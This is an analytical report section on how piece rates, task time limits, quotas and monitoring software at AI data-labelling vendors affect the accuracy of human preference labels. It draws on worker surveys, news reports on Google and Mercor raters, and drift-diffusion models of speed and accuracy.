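Workers with the extra incentive spent longer on each image, so *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* suggests that organisations could pay per image to keep the longer times from raising labour costs. But workers would then earn nothing more for the extra minutes, so the buyer would unintentionally give them a reason to speed up again.

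### Handing the work to a chatbot

A rater paid per task can also earn more by having a chatbot do the work. There is good evidence that many online workers do this when the task involves writing, but much weaker evidence that pay per task is the cause.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, offered Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper, a task they expected to take about four minutes. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from human ones and checked its results against records of what workers typed and pasted. They estimated that workers had used a chatbot for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries. They attributed this to pay, because a chatbot lets workers produce more and so earn more.

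The same group repeated the task on Prolific with 168 workers at £9 an hour, and again about a third appeared to have used a chatbot (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). In a further trial with 720 workers, the researchers asked some not to use chatbots and showed them the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. Estimated use fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. Neither study compared pay schemes, so neither can show whether hourly pay would have reduced chatbot use.

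Work from 2025 and 2026 hasn't filled that gap. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed chatbot use, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. The paper also cites a 2025 study by a different Zhang and colleagues, in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using a chatbot for open-ended questions. Only two survey respondents said that incentives such as fair pay and enough time made chatbot use less common. The paper leaves the effect of incentives and working conditions for future research.

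Summarising is mostly writing, while a preference label can take a single click, so a rater who consults a chatbot mainly saves reading time. Some projects also ask for writing. NVIDIA required its raters to justify every choice in words and barred them from using AI tools, but the Prolific results suggest that such rules are hard to enforce. A written justification is therefore weaker evidence of careful reading than it used to be. A chatbot's justification may even look better than one the rater wrote. In the Prolific study, the summaries that the classifier attributed to chatbots kept 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, against 31% for the others.

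Those summaries were also much more alike. If several raters consult the same chatbot, their labels will probably agree more often, and a vendor that measures quality by agreement may reward them for it. The reward model would then learn the chatbot's preferences as if they were human. With hourly pay, raters would no longer earn more by finishing early, but they would still be tempted to use a chatbot to avoid tedious reading.

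### What the vendors recommend

Companies that sell labelling services disagree about whether to pay by the hour or by the task, and each has a commercial interest in the answer. Mercor generally recommends hourly pay, at least at the start of a project. It argues that people paid per task rush through the instructions and do as little as they can get away with.

Mercor also raises two problems that the experiments above didn't test. When people can skip tasks, a piece rate encourages them to pick the short and easy ones, so the finished dataset contains too few hard cases. Instructions also change often, and each change alters how long a task takes, so a piece rate that was fair in the first week may be too low by the fourth. micro1, which also recommends hourly pay, adds that a piece rate discourages people from rereading the instructions or asking for clarification, since they lose money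 while they wait for an answer.

Pareto, in *Should You Pay Per Task or By Hour?*, defends pay per task for experts. The experienced data workers it surveyed, including language specialists and people with PhDs, strongly preferred it. They felt that an hourly wage undervalued them because they worked faster than others with no loss of quality. This preference is plausible, since the fastest of Herbst's typists also tended to refuse a fixed wage. But it is weak evidence of good work, because people who work fast by skimming have the same reason to prefer pay per task, and Pareto doesn't report accuracy under the two schemes. Pareto also accepts that hourly pay suits complex, unpredictable or changing tasks, which include many comparisons of long AI responses.

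Mercor and micro1, the two companies that favour hourly pay, both take in more when the work takes longer, because Mercor adds a percentage to what the worker earns and micro1 bills its clients for total hours. Mercor concedes that hourly pay gives people no reason to be efficient. It suggests watching for workers who are unusually slow, and lists a cap on the paid time per task as another option. micro1 advises checking each person's hours against the project average. These remedies bring back some of the pressure that hourly pay was meant to remove. A rater who checks every fact will look slow beside colleagues who don't, and any reading past the cap is unpaid.

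The developer's contract with the vendor can matter as much as the rater's contract. micro1 warns that developers often pay the vendor per task while the vendor pays its workers by the hour. The vendor then profits from every minute saved, so it has a strong incentive to tell its workers to go as fast as possible.

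## Time limits and quotas at data vendors

Vendors set the pace of labelling mainly through the AET. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of respondents had to meet AETs. The pressure on a rater depends largely on what the vendor does when a task takes longer than its AET.

### What happens when the timer runs out

Raters often can't tell whether the vendor or its client set the time limit. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) quotes a Google statement that its suppliers determine raters' working conditions, including their hours and tasks. That seems to cover time limits too, but Google also runs the portal where some raters do their work.

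Raters see little on screen besides the task and a timer. Allen had a few minutes to label each search result, which was "less time than it takes to do the job right", and could not ask a colleague about a hard one. A worker at Digitive, a subcontractor on Google projects, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that people may be halfway through a task before they get any clarification about an unrealistic AET. Raters also can't tell whether they are slower than everyone else.

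Some vendors stop paying at the AET. A worker at the vendor Telus described having five minutes to check that a YouTube video broke no rules, even if the video was three hours long. A worker who took ten minutes was paid for five. On some projects at Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelance workers, tasks expired at a maximum time, and the worker was then paid nothing for them. A former Outlier worker described one project that gave people two hours to provoke an AI model into misbehaving, and anyone who failed lost two hours' pay.

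Capping pay for each task at the average time underpays raters when task lengths vary, even if the vendor has estimated the average correctly. Suppose half of all tasks take three minutes and half take nine, so the AET is six. A vendor that pays for actual time up to the AET pays for three minutes on the short tasks and six on the long ones, an average of 4.5 minutes of pay for six minutes of work. A quarter of the rater's time goes unpaid, all of it on the long tasks. The former Outlier worker had this kind of mix on projects with an expected time of five minutes, where some tasks involved reading an essay, grading it and writing feedback. If the vendor instead looks only at a rater's average time over a week, the AET works like a quota and this problem disappears.

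Raters who work slowly can also lose access to tasks. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that vendors often use automated systems to flag workers who miss a target, and may suspend them until they pass a new test. In the survey, 31% of respondents reported a suspension, and 88% of those were not paid during it. Not all of these suspensions were for slow work, and many workers could not have said why they were suspended. Only 14% of respondents found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear.

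Speed can even help a rater's quality score. The former Outlier worker said managers discouraged appeals against unfair marks and advised workers to do more tasks instead, because more good work would raise their average. A worker at GlobalLogic, a vendor owned by Hitachi, said the required accuracy was 97%. At that level, a rater needs 33 clean reviews to offset one bad mark. A faster rater gets those reviews sooner, as long as the reviewers don't notice the haste.

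Unpaid waiting lowers raters' effective hourly pay, so each paid minute matters more to them. Of those surveyed, 85% had to be on call when no tasks were available, and 26% spent more than eight hours a week waiting at the computer. A rater who worked the survey's median of 29 paid hours a week at the median $15 an hour, and waited another eight hours unpaid, would earn $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. Only 22 respondents had worked out their own hourly pay with waiting included, and 73% of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point. Tasks may also not last long once they appear. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, described leaving the computer on overnight and starting at 3 a.m. because well-paid jobs sometimes appeared then.

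Many raters can't easily leave for a job with a slower pace. In NPR's *Google's ghost workers are demanding to be seen by the tech giant* (2023), raters at Appen said health conditions or family needs required them to work from home. Losing access to tasks is therefore a greater threat to them than to someone with other options.

### When the vendor profits from speed

A vendor's contract can make short AETs attractive to the vendor. micro1 warns about vendors paid per task. As an illustration, suppose a developer pays the vendor $8 per comparison and raters earn $20 an hour. The table shows one hour of one rater's work, leaving out the vendor's other costs.

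| Minutes per comparison | Comparisons | Developer pays | Rater earns | Vendor keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 2.5 | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| 12 | 5 | $40 | $20 | $20 |
| 6 | 10 | $80 | $20 | $60 |

Cutting the time per task from 12 minutes to six triples what the vendor keeps but doesn't raise the rater's wage. The vendor is in effect paid a piece rate, so it gains when raters work faster.

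In this example, refusing to pay for poor labels would make the six-minute pace less profitable than the 12-minute pace only if the developer rejected more than half of the hurried labels. Even guessing would pick the better response about half the time, and developers can rarely afford to check enough labels to reject that many.

A cap on paid time moves the cost of slow tasks from the vendor to the rater. If a vendor receives $8 per comparison and pays raters $20 an hour for at most 12 minutes, a comparison that takes 24 minutes costs the vendor $4 in wages instead of $8. The vendor keeps $4 instead of nothing, and the rater's pay for those 24 minutes falls to $10 an hour.

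Competition between vendors adds to the pressure. Another Digitive worker recalled a meeting where the man in charge of all the Google rating projects said, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". He explained that the company had not yet secured the project. GlobalLogic hires through at least seven staffing firms, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity suggest it may use this arrangement to make the firms bid against one another on labour costs.

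Billing by the hour doesn't necessarily remove the pressure. A vendor that earns more when work takes longer has less reason to shorten the AET, but its client pays for every extra minute and may ask the vendor to shorten it. The mismatch is a plausible cause of the time limits on Google's projects, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it because neither Google nor its vendors appear to have published the terms on which Google pays for rating.

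### Raters of Google products, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, Alba reported for Bloomberg on the contract workers who checked answers from Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. Internal documents showed deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Six workers said their workload had grown and their tasks had become more complex over the previous year, as Google tried to catch up with OpenAI. One Appen worker had a task close to ordinary preference labelling, which involved comparing two answers about the latest news on Florida's ban on gender-affirming care and rating each for helpfulness and relevance.

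The instructions called for fairly light checking. Raters could look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and did not need to "perform a rigorous fact check". In one example, an answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which the instructions classed as a minor error. Another example concerned evidence about the right dose of a blood pressure drug. A Bard rater could therefore have let an error through because of the deadline or because the instructions tolerated it, so longer deadlines alone might not have fixed the problem.

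At Accenture, another of Google's vendors, workers wrote sample responses for Bard. People familiar with the project told Alba that the job was to file as many as possible each day. Alba doesn't report a fixed quota, but an open-ended demand can be harder to satisfy than a quota, because no number of finished tasks is clearly enough.

Two months before Alba's article appeared, an Appen rater named Ed Stackhouse wrote to Congress, arguing that the speed at which raters had to review content could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. Stackhouse also told Alba that a type of AI flagged raters who took their time. Google disputed that AI automatically flagged people for exceeding time targets, and said that Appen was responsible for all performance reviews. Appen did not respond. Stackhouse offered no measurements of how accurate the hurried labels were.

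In June 2023, Appen dismissed six of its Google raters, citing "business conditions". The six complained to the National Labor Relations Board that Stackhouse's letter had led Appen to fire them illegally for organising. Appen reinstated them later that month. Stackhouse confirmed in an Alphabet Workers Union press release that the group had received back pay, but said that "the threat of termination is always there."

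In response to concerns about quality, Google said that some of the workers worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. It also said that ratings "don't directly impact the output" of its models and are only one of several ways it improves accuracy. The ratings could still have a large indirect effect through a reward model. This would be less of a concern if Google used them only to test its models, but it also said that they provide feedback to improve the models.

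Members of Congress soon raised Stackhouse's concern with nine AI companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Scale AI, in a letter that Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office (2023) announced in *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies*. In the letter, published by Sen. Edward Markey's office (2023), they wrote that workers had to screen out dangerous chatbot answers but might have little time to assess them. They criticised companies for withholding payments from workers who had no way to appeal to a human, and described constant surveillance through keystroke logs, screenshots and webcam photos. Stackhouse confirmed the letter's account of strict working conditions to Verdict.

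Until late 2024, GlobalLogic's Gemini raters were instructed to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, for example in coding or mathematics, according to Android Authority. This gave them one way to deal with tasks they couldn't do well in the time allowed. A new rule then required them to rate the parts they understood and note that the subject was outside their field. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* lists two exceptions, for prompts missing a lot of information and for harmful content that required a consent form. TechCrunch first reported the change. One contractor objected that skipping had sent such tasks to people who knew more about them. Google again replied that the ratings did not directly affect its algorithms.

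The time limits made the new rule matter more, because a rater who knows little about a subject needs longer to judge it but gets no extra time. Under the rule, raters label such tasks and attach a note instead of skipping them and leaving them unlabeled until someone else takes them. This may do little harm if the developer uses the notes to discard or discount those labels. Otherwise, guesses about code and medicine go into the data with the same weight as an expert's judgment.

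In September 2025, the Guardian reported that the time per task for some raters of Google products had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, and WIRED reported five-minute timers. A Digitive worker also described a five-minute limit to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, saying the work involved fact-checking "all day with a strict handling time".

No vendor or developer appears to have published label accuracy from before and after a cut in a time limit, such as one from 30 minutes to 15. That comparison would be a good way to measure how the limit affects labels, especially if the raters and the type of task stayed the same. The reporting establishes that the limits existed and that many workers found them too short, but not how many more labels were wrong because of them. Vendors may well have the figures. One Telus worker said the company scored raters every week on quality-control tasks, so it could compare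 scores from before and after it shortened an AET.

Andrew Lauzon, one of GlobalLogic's "super raters" (people with advanced degrees or specialist backgrounds, such as teachers and writers), also gave the five-minute figure. In an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, he said GlobalLogic told raters who didn't know something to ask Gemini, finish in five minutes and move on, so that it could collect as many data points as possible. If he is right, the vendor encouraged what other projects forbid as cheating, and the labels may partly reflect Gemini's evaluation of its own answers. Lauzon was a union member whom GlobalLogic had recently dismissed, so he had reason to be critical, but his claim is specific enough for the company to confirm or deny.

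GlobalLogic dismissed Lauzon and more than 200 other contract workers on Google's AI projects in August 2025. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) summarises WIRED's report on the cuts. Many workers linked the cuts to complaints about pay and conditions, but Lauzon's employer told him only that the project was winding down. Google said GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were the employers and were responsible for working conditions. GlobalLogic had not yet commented. A Digitive worker called the AET "the almighty driver", particularly because of all the layoffs. With colleagues losing their jobs and no clear standard to meet, some people worked as fast as they could until they burned out.

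### How far the survey can be trusted

AWU-CWA and TechEquity ran their survey between April and July 2025. They tested the questions on union members, then posted the survey on major social media platforms and shared it through worker networks. They also interviewed 15 of the 160 respondents for about an hour each. Recruiting this way probably attracted people with a grievance, so the percentages describe only the respondents.

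Some of the findings are also based on few people. If 69% of the 160 respondents had AETs, that is about 110 people, and the "more than half" who often found them too short could be as few as 56. But the respondents worked for 28 vendors, most commonly Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, so the complaint is unlikely to be about one badly run company.

The survey's best evidence is that more than 60% of workers said they at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it to someone else because the AET was too short, and 33% said they did so frequently every week. These are self-reports, but people can usually remember skipping a task more reliably than they can judge their own accuracy. Skipping can also leave the longest tasks with too few labels, much as piece rates can.

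Time limits are hard to separate from the other problems the survey found. Only 15% of respondents considered their training highly effective, and 46% said they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for several times a week or more. A fact checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of all poor or unusable work. A rater who has to reread confusing instructions on every task has less time for the responses, so an AET that would be adequate with clear instructions may be too short without them.

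### Tracking software at Mercor and Outlier

Reports on Mercor describe targets that changed after people had accepted the work. In late 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta called Musen, which employed about 5,000 people at its peak, and invited workers to join a very similar project called Nova. Musen paid $21 an hour, and Nova's pay started at $16. Futurism reports that Mercor justified the lower pay in its offer email by promising steadier work and more hours a week. According to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, a Mercor spokesperson called the information inaccurate but would not say which details were wrong, and stressed that the work was temporary.

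The journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 workers across the data industry, wrote the fullest account of time pressure at Mercor. 凤凰网 published a Chinese version, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace themselves"), in 2026. Almost all of the workers said that demands rose during a project while the allowed time and the pay fell. Mercor removed people who couldn't keep up and replaced them with new recruits.

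The time allowed per task for one retail specialist working for Mercor fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. Her job was to write prompts that a chatbot would fail on, which is harder to do quickly than comparing two responses, so the cuts can't be converted into an equivalent limit for preference labels. The shorter limits led her to break Mercor's ban on using AI in this work. She asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her prompts harder, then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded machine-written.

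Another of Dzieza's interviewees, Katya, did work closer to preference labelling. She rated conversations between users and a chatbot on how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate. Tasks on that project were scarce. A manager would announce on Slack that new ones would arrive in half an hour, and everyone would then race to complete as many as possible while a progress bar showed how few were left. The scarcity created time pressure even without a strict timer, because raters who took longer over each conversation got fewer of them.

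Mercor tracks working time with a program called Insightful, and its help pages include a guide to the program. A television writer named Chris told Dzieza that the program logged his hours to the second and monitored everything he did on his computer. Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive, and if he typed nothing for a few minutes, he got a message asking whether he had been working. The companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and to stop people cheating with AI. Insightful says on a marketing page that Mercor saves up to $9 million a week by not paying for work that contractors haven't done. That figure comes from the software's seller, but paying remote workers by the hour does require some check on their hours.

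Typing is a particularly poor measure of effort in preference labelling, which consists mostly of reading. Software that tracks keystrokes may count a rater who skims two long responses and types a quick justification as more active than one who spends five minutes reading them and then clicks once.

The software also led Chris to hide how long his work took. He had seen colleagues mention on Slack that a difficult task had run over, then disappear from the project the next day. He began turning Insightful off while he read the instructions so that his recorded time looked shorter. When he reached the limit, he stopped the timer and finished the task unpaid.

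This unpaid work probably protects quality in the short run, because raters still spend as long as the task needs. But it also distorts the figures that a vendor might use to set the next AET. Suppose a comparison takes 20 minutes to judge carefully and the AET is 12. If the most conscientious raters stop the timer for the other eight minutes, the vendor's records will show 12 minutes of work, and the vendor will have reason to think that the limit is long enough and perhaps could be even lower.

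Dzieza's account doesn't establish why the times fell. Mercor says it charges clients a percentage on top of workers' pay, so shortening tasks would have reduced its revenue if it billed for these projects that way. A client may have wanted to reduce its bill, or managers may have adjusted the target to match experienced workers who had become faster.

Tracking has since become a legal issue in Europe. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI's Outlier under the EU's data protection law, in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. The complaints challenge how much data the platform collects through screen monitoring and identity checks, and whether it has legal grounds to collect it (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying it discloses its practices and that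 contributors agree to them. As of early November, no regulator had found any wrongdoing. The complaints concern privacy, so even if they succeed, Outlier could keep its time limits and enforce them with a timer on each task.

In 2024, contractors who worked on Google Help for Accenture negotiated a union contract that bans software for tracking their keystrokes and mouse movements.

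## How long a careful comparison takes

An average adult reads about 238 words a minute, according to a 2019 review of reading research cited in *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025). At that speed, a 50-word prompt and two 500-word responses take 4.4 minutes to read once. Raters of Google products have described limits of five, 15 and 30 minutes on their tasks. The table shows what each limit would leave for a comparison of this length if a fact check takes three minutes.

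| Time limit | Left after one reading | Left after two readings | Fact checks that still fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 35 seconds | none | none |
| 15 minutes | 10.6 minutes | 6.2 minutes | 2 |
| 30 minutes | 25.6 minutes | 21.2 minutes | 7 |

Reading takes the same time under every limit, so a shorter limit mostly reduces the time for checking. Cutting the limit from 30 minutes to 15 removes about 70% of the time left after two readings. Under a five-minute limit, a rater can read everything once and has half a minute left to decide and write any justification.

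A slower reader, at 180 words a minute, needs 5.8 minutes for one reading, so a five-minute limit runs out before the rater reaches the end. Code, mathematics and text in a second language probably take longer still. AlpacaFarm estimates no more than a minute per pair, which leaves time for 238 words in all and is realistic only for short responses.

### Measured times for pairs of stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports measured times for pairs of about this length. Seven undergraduates in English and psychology each judged 60 pairs of AI-written stories, which averaged about 530 words per story. For each pair, they chose the better story overall and on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and could not choose a tie. They worked independently over seven days for a flat $100.

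The September 2026 version of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* gives an overall median of 5.2 minutes per pair. Reading both stories once at average speed takes about 4.5 minutes, which leaves about 40 seconds for six answers and any rereading. But the raters' individual medians ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. At 108 seconds, a rater would have to read almost 600 words a minute to finish both stories, even if answering took no time.

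The researchers kept the fastest rater's labels, explaining that this rater was an English major and professional reader who had worked at a steady pace throughout. They also recalculated the results with each rater removed in turn. Removing the fastest rater changed the preference rates by 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, while removing some of the slower raters changed them by up to 4.1. The September version had reported a shift of roughly 2 to 4 points for the fastest rater.

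The recalculation is weaker evidence of careful rating than it seems. Overall, the raters chose the story from the newer "reasoning" model 55.2% of the time. If one of the seven had flipped a coin for every pair, removing that rater would have raised the figure to only 56.1%. Because the change is less than a percentage point even when a rater guesses throughout, the recalculation can't establish that a rater was careful. A steady pace can't establish it either, because a rater can skim at a steady pace.

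The fastest rater preferred GPT-5's story to GPT-4o's in 16 of 20 pairs. The researchers had randomised the order of the stories, so a rater who guessed would have only about a 0.6% chance of choosing GPT-5 at least 16 times. This rater was probably not guessing, but may still have skimmed. GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter on average, which a reader can notice within a paragraph, and the raters as a group tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences.

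Speed alone therefore doesn't prove carelessness. A vendor that rejected every label made in less time than an average reader needs would have discarded most of this rater's work, and possibly lost a skilled reader. But the flat fee rewarded speed. At their median times, the fastest rater earned roughly $56 an hour and the slowest about $14.

### Why pressure costs accuracy

Psychologists often explain the tradeoff between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence, which rises when something favours response A and falls when something favours response B. After *t* minutes the total is

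E(*t*) = *v* × *t* + B(*t*)

The drift, *v*, is the difference in quality between the two responses as the rater sees it. B(*t*) is random noise, such as a misread sentence or a lucky first impression. The rater chooses A when the total reaches a boundary, +*h*, and B when it reaches −*h*. A cautious rater has a high boundary, which gives the noise time to average out, because the drift grows in proportion to time while the noise typically grows only with the square root of time. With a low boundary, an early run of noise can carry the total to the wrong boundary.

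Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give formulas for the chance of choosing the better response and for the average time taken:

P(better response) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × *h* × *v*))

average time = (*h* / *v*) × tanh(*h* × *v*)

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. When the responses are equally good, the average time is *h*². The choices alone follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the boundary sets how steeply they respond to a difference in quality. Halving the boundary has the same effect on choices as halving the commitment level θ in the flattened curve that Liu, Cai and colleagues describe.

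*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) describes the boundary as the result of weighing more accurate beliefs against the drawbacks of waiting. A piece rate or a short AET increases those drawbacks. The table uses illustrative numbers to show what happens if pressure halves a rater's boundary from 2 to 1.

| Comparison | Difference in quality (*v*) | Better response chosen, boundary 2 | Better response chosen, boundary 1 | Average minutes, boundary 2 | Average minutes, boundary 1 |
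| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 2 | over 99.9% | 98% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Close | 0.5 | 88% | 73% | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Nearly tied | 0.1 | 60% | 55% | 3.9 | 1.0 |

Accuracy falls most on the close comparison, by 15 percentage points, and least on the clear one, by about two. It falls by only five points on the near tie because even the cautious rater was not far from guessing. A wrong choice there also matters less. The hurried rater would still pass nearly all golden questions with obvious answers.

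*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2010 experiment by Milosavljevic and colleagues in which the model accounted for both the accuracy and the timing of choices under high and low time pressure. But *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) points out that the simple version of the model predicts overly long times for close choices. One likely reason is that people who still have no favourite after a while conclude that the options are about equally good and stop comparing them.

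The model also fits comparisons of long responses less well than it fits quick choices. In the equation, evidence about both options arrives from the start, but a rater halfway through the first response knows nothing about the second. The model allows for this with a fixed delay before the decision begins, called non-decision time. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat this delay as constant for pictures, but for language it may depend on the text. For two 500-word responses, the delay may make up most of the recorded time. A time limit shorter than the reading time then lowers the boundary and also forces the rater to choose before seeing all the evidence.

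### What a quick choice can mean

In the table above, a cautious rater judging a clear comparison and a hurried rater judging a near tie both take one minute on average, but the cautious rater is almost always right and the hurried one is close to guessing. A quick choice can therefore come from a strong preference or from skipped reading.

Most research on using response times to train reward models assumes the first explanation. The attraction is that times can show how strong a preference is when the choices can't. Suppose one response beats its rival by 1.5 and another beats its rival by 2. With a boundary of 2, raters choose the better response 99.8% of the time in the first case and 99.97% in the second, so 100 labels on each pair would usually be unanimous or nearly so. But the average times are 1.33 minutes and 1 minute, a difference that a researcher could detect with far fewer labels.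 If each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1, the two formulas combine into

*v* = *h* × (average choice) / (average time)

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) combines choices and response times in this way for a system that selects which comparison to show next. Sawarni and colleagues extended the approach to data that the system didn't select, as in most preference labelling. They proved that for simple linear reward models, error grows exponentially with the strength of preferences when training uses choices alone, but only polynomially when it also uses response times. Their method also did better than choice-only training in tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including a task with images. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) offers a method that also works with other models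 of decision-making.

These gains depend on knowing the boundary or on raters sharing one. If the method assumes a boundary of 2 and a hurried rater's boundary is 1, the formula above makes each of that rater's preferences look twice as strong as it is. The method would then give the most weight to hurried labels, even though they are the least reliable.

Echenique and colleagues address a different problem, disagreement among raters. Suppose three raters prefer response A by 0.25 each and a fourth prefers B by 1.5. With a boundary of 2, A gets about 55% of the votes, although the average preference favours B. The first three raters take an average of 3.7 minutes and the fourth takes 1.3, so the times show the difference in strength. Echenique and colleagues proved that they could recover the average preference from choices and times, even if each anonymous rater labels only one comparison.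 In tests on simulated data and on choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, their method did as well as one that was given the boundary in advance, while the choice-only method stayed biased regardless of the amount of data.

Their main method lets raters have different tastes but assumes that all raters share one boundary, though they suggest adjustments for when boundaries differ. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), which uses response times to adapt a reward model to new types of rater, also fixes the boundary in advance. Pay and time pressure make a shared boundary doubtful, since a vendor's workforce may include hourly raters with time to think and piece-rate raters in a hurry. If a model assumes the same boundary for both groups, any shortcut that the hurried raters share, such as picking the longer response, would carry extra weight.

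### A test on real preference labels

ResponseRank assumes only that each rater answers faster when their preference is stronger. Kaufmann and colleagues sort comparisons into groups, for example by rater, and use response times only to rank comparisons within each group. This keeps a slow reader from appearing to have weak preferences about everything. On simulated data, the method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons.

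They then tried it on MultiPref, which records how long each rater spent. They grouped the comparisons by rater and text length, trained reward models on the grouped data, and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Models trained with response times scored 47.2, no better than models trained with random rankings (47.7) and worse than models trained the ordinary way (52.6). Ranking comparisons by how far the four raters agreed raised the score to 55.6, so the method could work, but response times did not provide a useful ranking on this dataset.

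Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the recorded times included more than the comparison itself. MultiPref's raters also judged several separate qualities and justified their preferences, so a long time could reflect a detailed justification. Normal variation in reading speed would also add noise, since reading 10% more slowly adds 26 seconds to a 4.4-minute reading. Some quick labels may have come from raters who skipped the reading, and the method would rank these as strong preferences. We can't separate these explanations using this experiment, but it is the closest test here to ordinary preference labelling, and its result is a reason to doubt that the simulated gains would occur in practice.

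Echenique and colleagues say that standard datasets for training language models don't yet log response times, although doing so would take little effort. Timestamps are often available, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), but the gap between two submissions may include a break or a search for facts. Tracking software can make raters appear to have decided faster than they did if they pause the timer to read, as one Mercor worker did with instructions.

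A vendor could still use times to find raters who skip the reading, by looking at patterns across many labels. A rater who reads everything should usually take longer over longer responses, and a cautious rater should take longer over close comparisons than clear ones. In the drift-diffusion example, the cautious rater spends almost four times as long on the near tie as on the clear comparison, while the hurried rater spends only twice as long. A rater whose times barely change with length or difficulty is therefore worth checking more closely. But if raters learn that the vendor watches their times, they can wait before clicking.

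### Timers that enforce reading

He and colleagues made participants wait before they could answer. The participants, recruited on Prolific, read an AI system's explanation of its answer to a question about a picture they couldn't see, then judged whether the answer was correct. The software locked the answer buttons for the time it takes to read the explanation at 238 words a minute, plus ten seconds for everything else on the screen. The wait was about 35 seconds for a 100-word explanation. Participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, but their bonus could not fall below zero.

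The timer was meant to stop people from skimming and clicking through, but the study can't show whether it worked because every condition included it. On one set of questions, half of the AI's answers were correct, and participants who saw only the explanation were right 59% of the time, excluding questions they marked as unsure. This low accuracy isn't evidence against the timer, because the explanations were sometimes convincing but wrong and these participants couldn't check the picture.

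For a 50-word prompt and two 500-word responses, the same rule would lock the buttons for four minutes and 35 seconds. Under a five-minute limit, the rater would have 25 seconds to answer. In the story study, the lock would rarely have delayed a rater with the typical time of 5.2 minutes, but the fastest rater would have waited almost three extra minutes on a typical pair. If that rater could read that quickly, the wait would have had no benefit.

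A shorter lock would avoid most of that waste. At 500 words a minute, the same comparison takes about two minutes to read, so a two-minute lock would stop only the fastest clicking. Neither lock can make raters read, and both work poorly for comparisons that a rater can settle early, for example when one response refuses a harmless request in its first line.

None of these studies randomly assigned raters to different time limits or locks on the same pairs of long AI responses. A vendor could do this cheaply by randomly giving raters 5, 15 or 30 minutes per pair at the same hourly pay, then comparing their labels with those of careful raters who had no limit. The drift-diffusion model predicts that shorter limits would reduce label quality most on close comparisons, so an experiment that used only obvious ones could miss most of the effect.

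## What raters rely on when they cannot read everything

Raters who can't finish reading still have to choose, and they usually do so by satisficing. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s for settling on the first option that is good enough. Satisficing raters stop at the first acceptable reason to prefer one response, even if reading more might change their choice.

Raters usually find the reasons that take the least effort first. A rater can see in a second that one response is twice as long as the other, but finding a wrong date in the sixth paragraph takes minutes and perhaps a web search. A rater who stops early therefore relies on surface heuristics to choose the label. In the drift-diffusion model, stopping early makes choices noisier. Satisficing, or settling for the first good-enough reason, also biases them towards the response favoured by the most visible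 features.

### The main surface heuristics

| Heuristic | Why it is cheap | When it misleads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the longer response | Length is visible without reading | The extra text is padding or contains errors |
| Choose the better layout | Bold text, headings and lists stand out at a glance | Neat formatting covers thin or wrong content |
| Choose the more confident tone | One or two sentences are enough to notice it | A wrong answer sounds certain and a right one admits doubt |
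| Choose the more fluent response | Awkward phrasing is noticeable even when skimming | Both responses read smoothly, or the fault is in the facts or logic |
| Choose by position on screen | It takes no reading at all | Position has nothing to do with quality |

Much of the evidence on these heuristics comes from arenas, public websites where people enter a prompt and vote for the better of two responses from unnamed AI models. The voters are unpaid and have no time limit, so their votes can show which features winning responses share but not how a deadline or piece rate would affect raters' choices.

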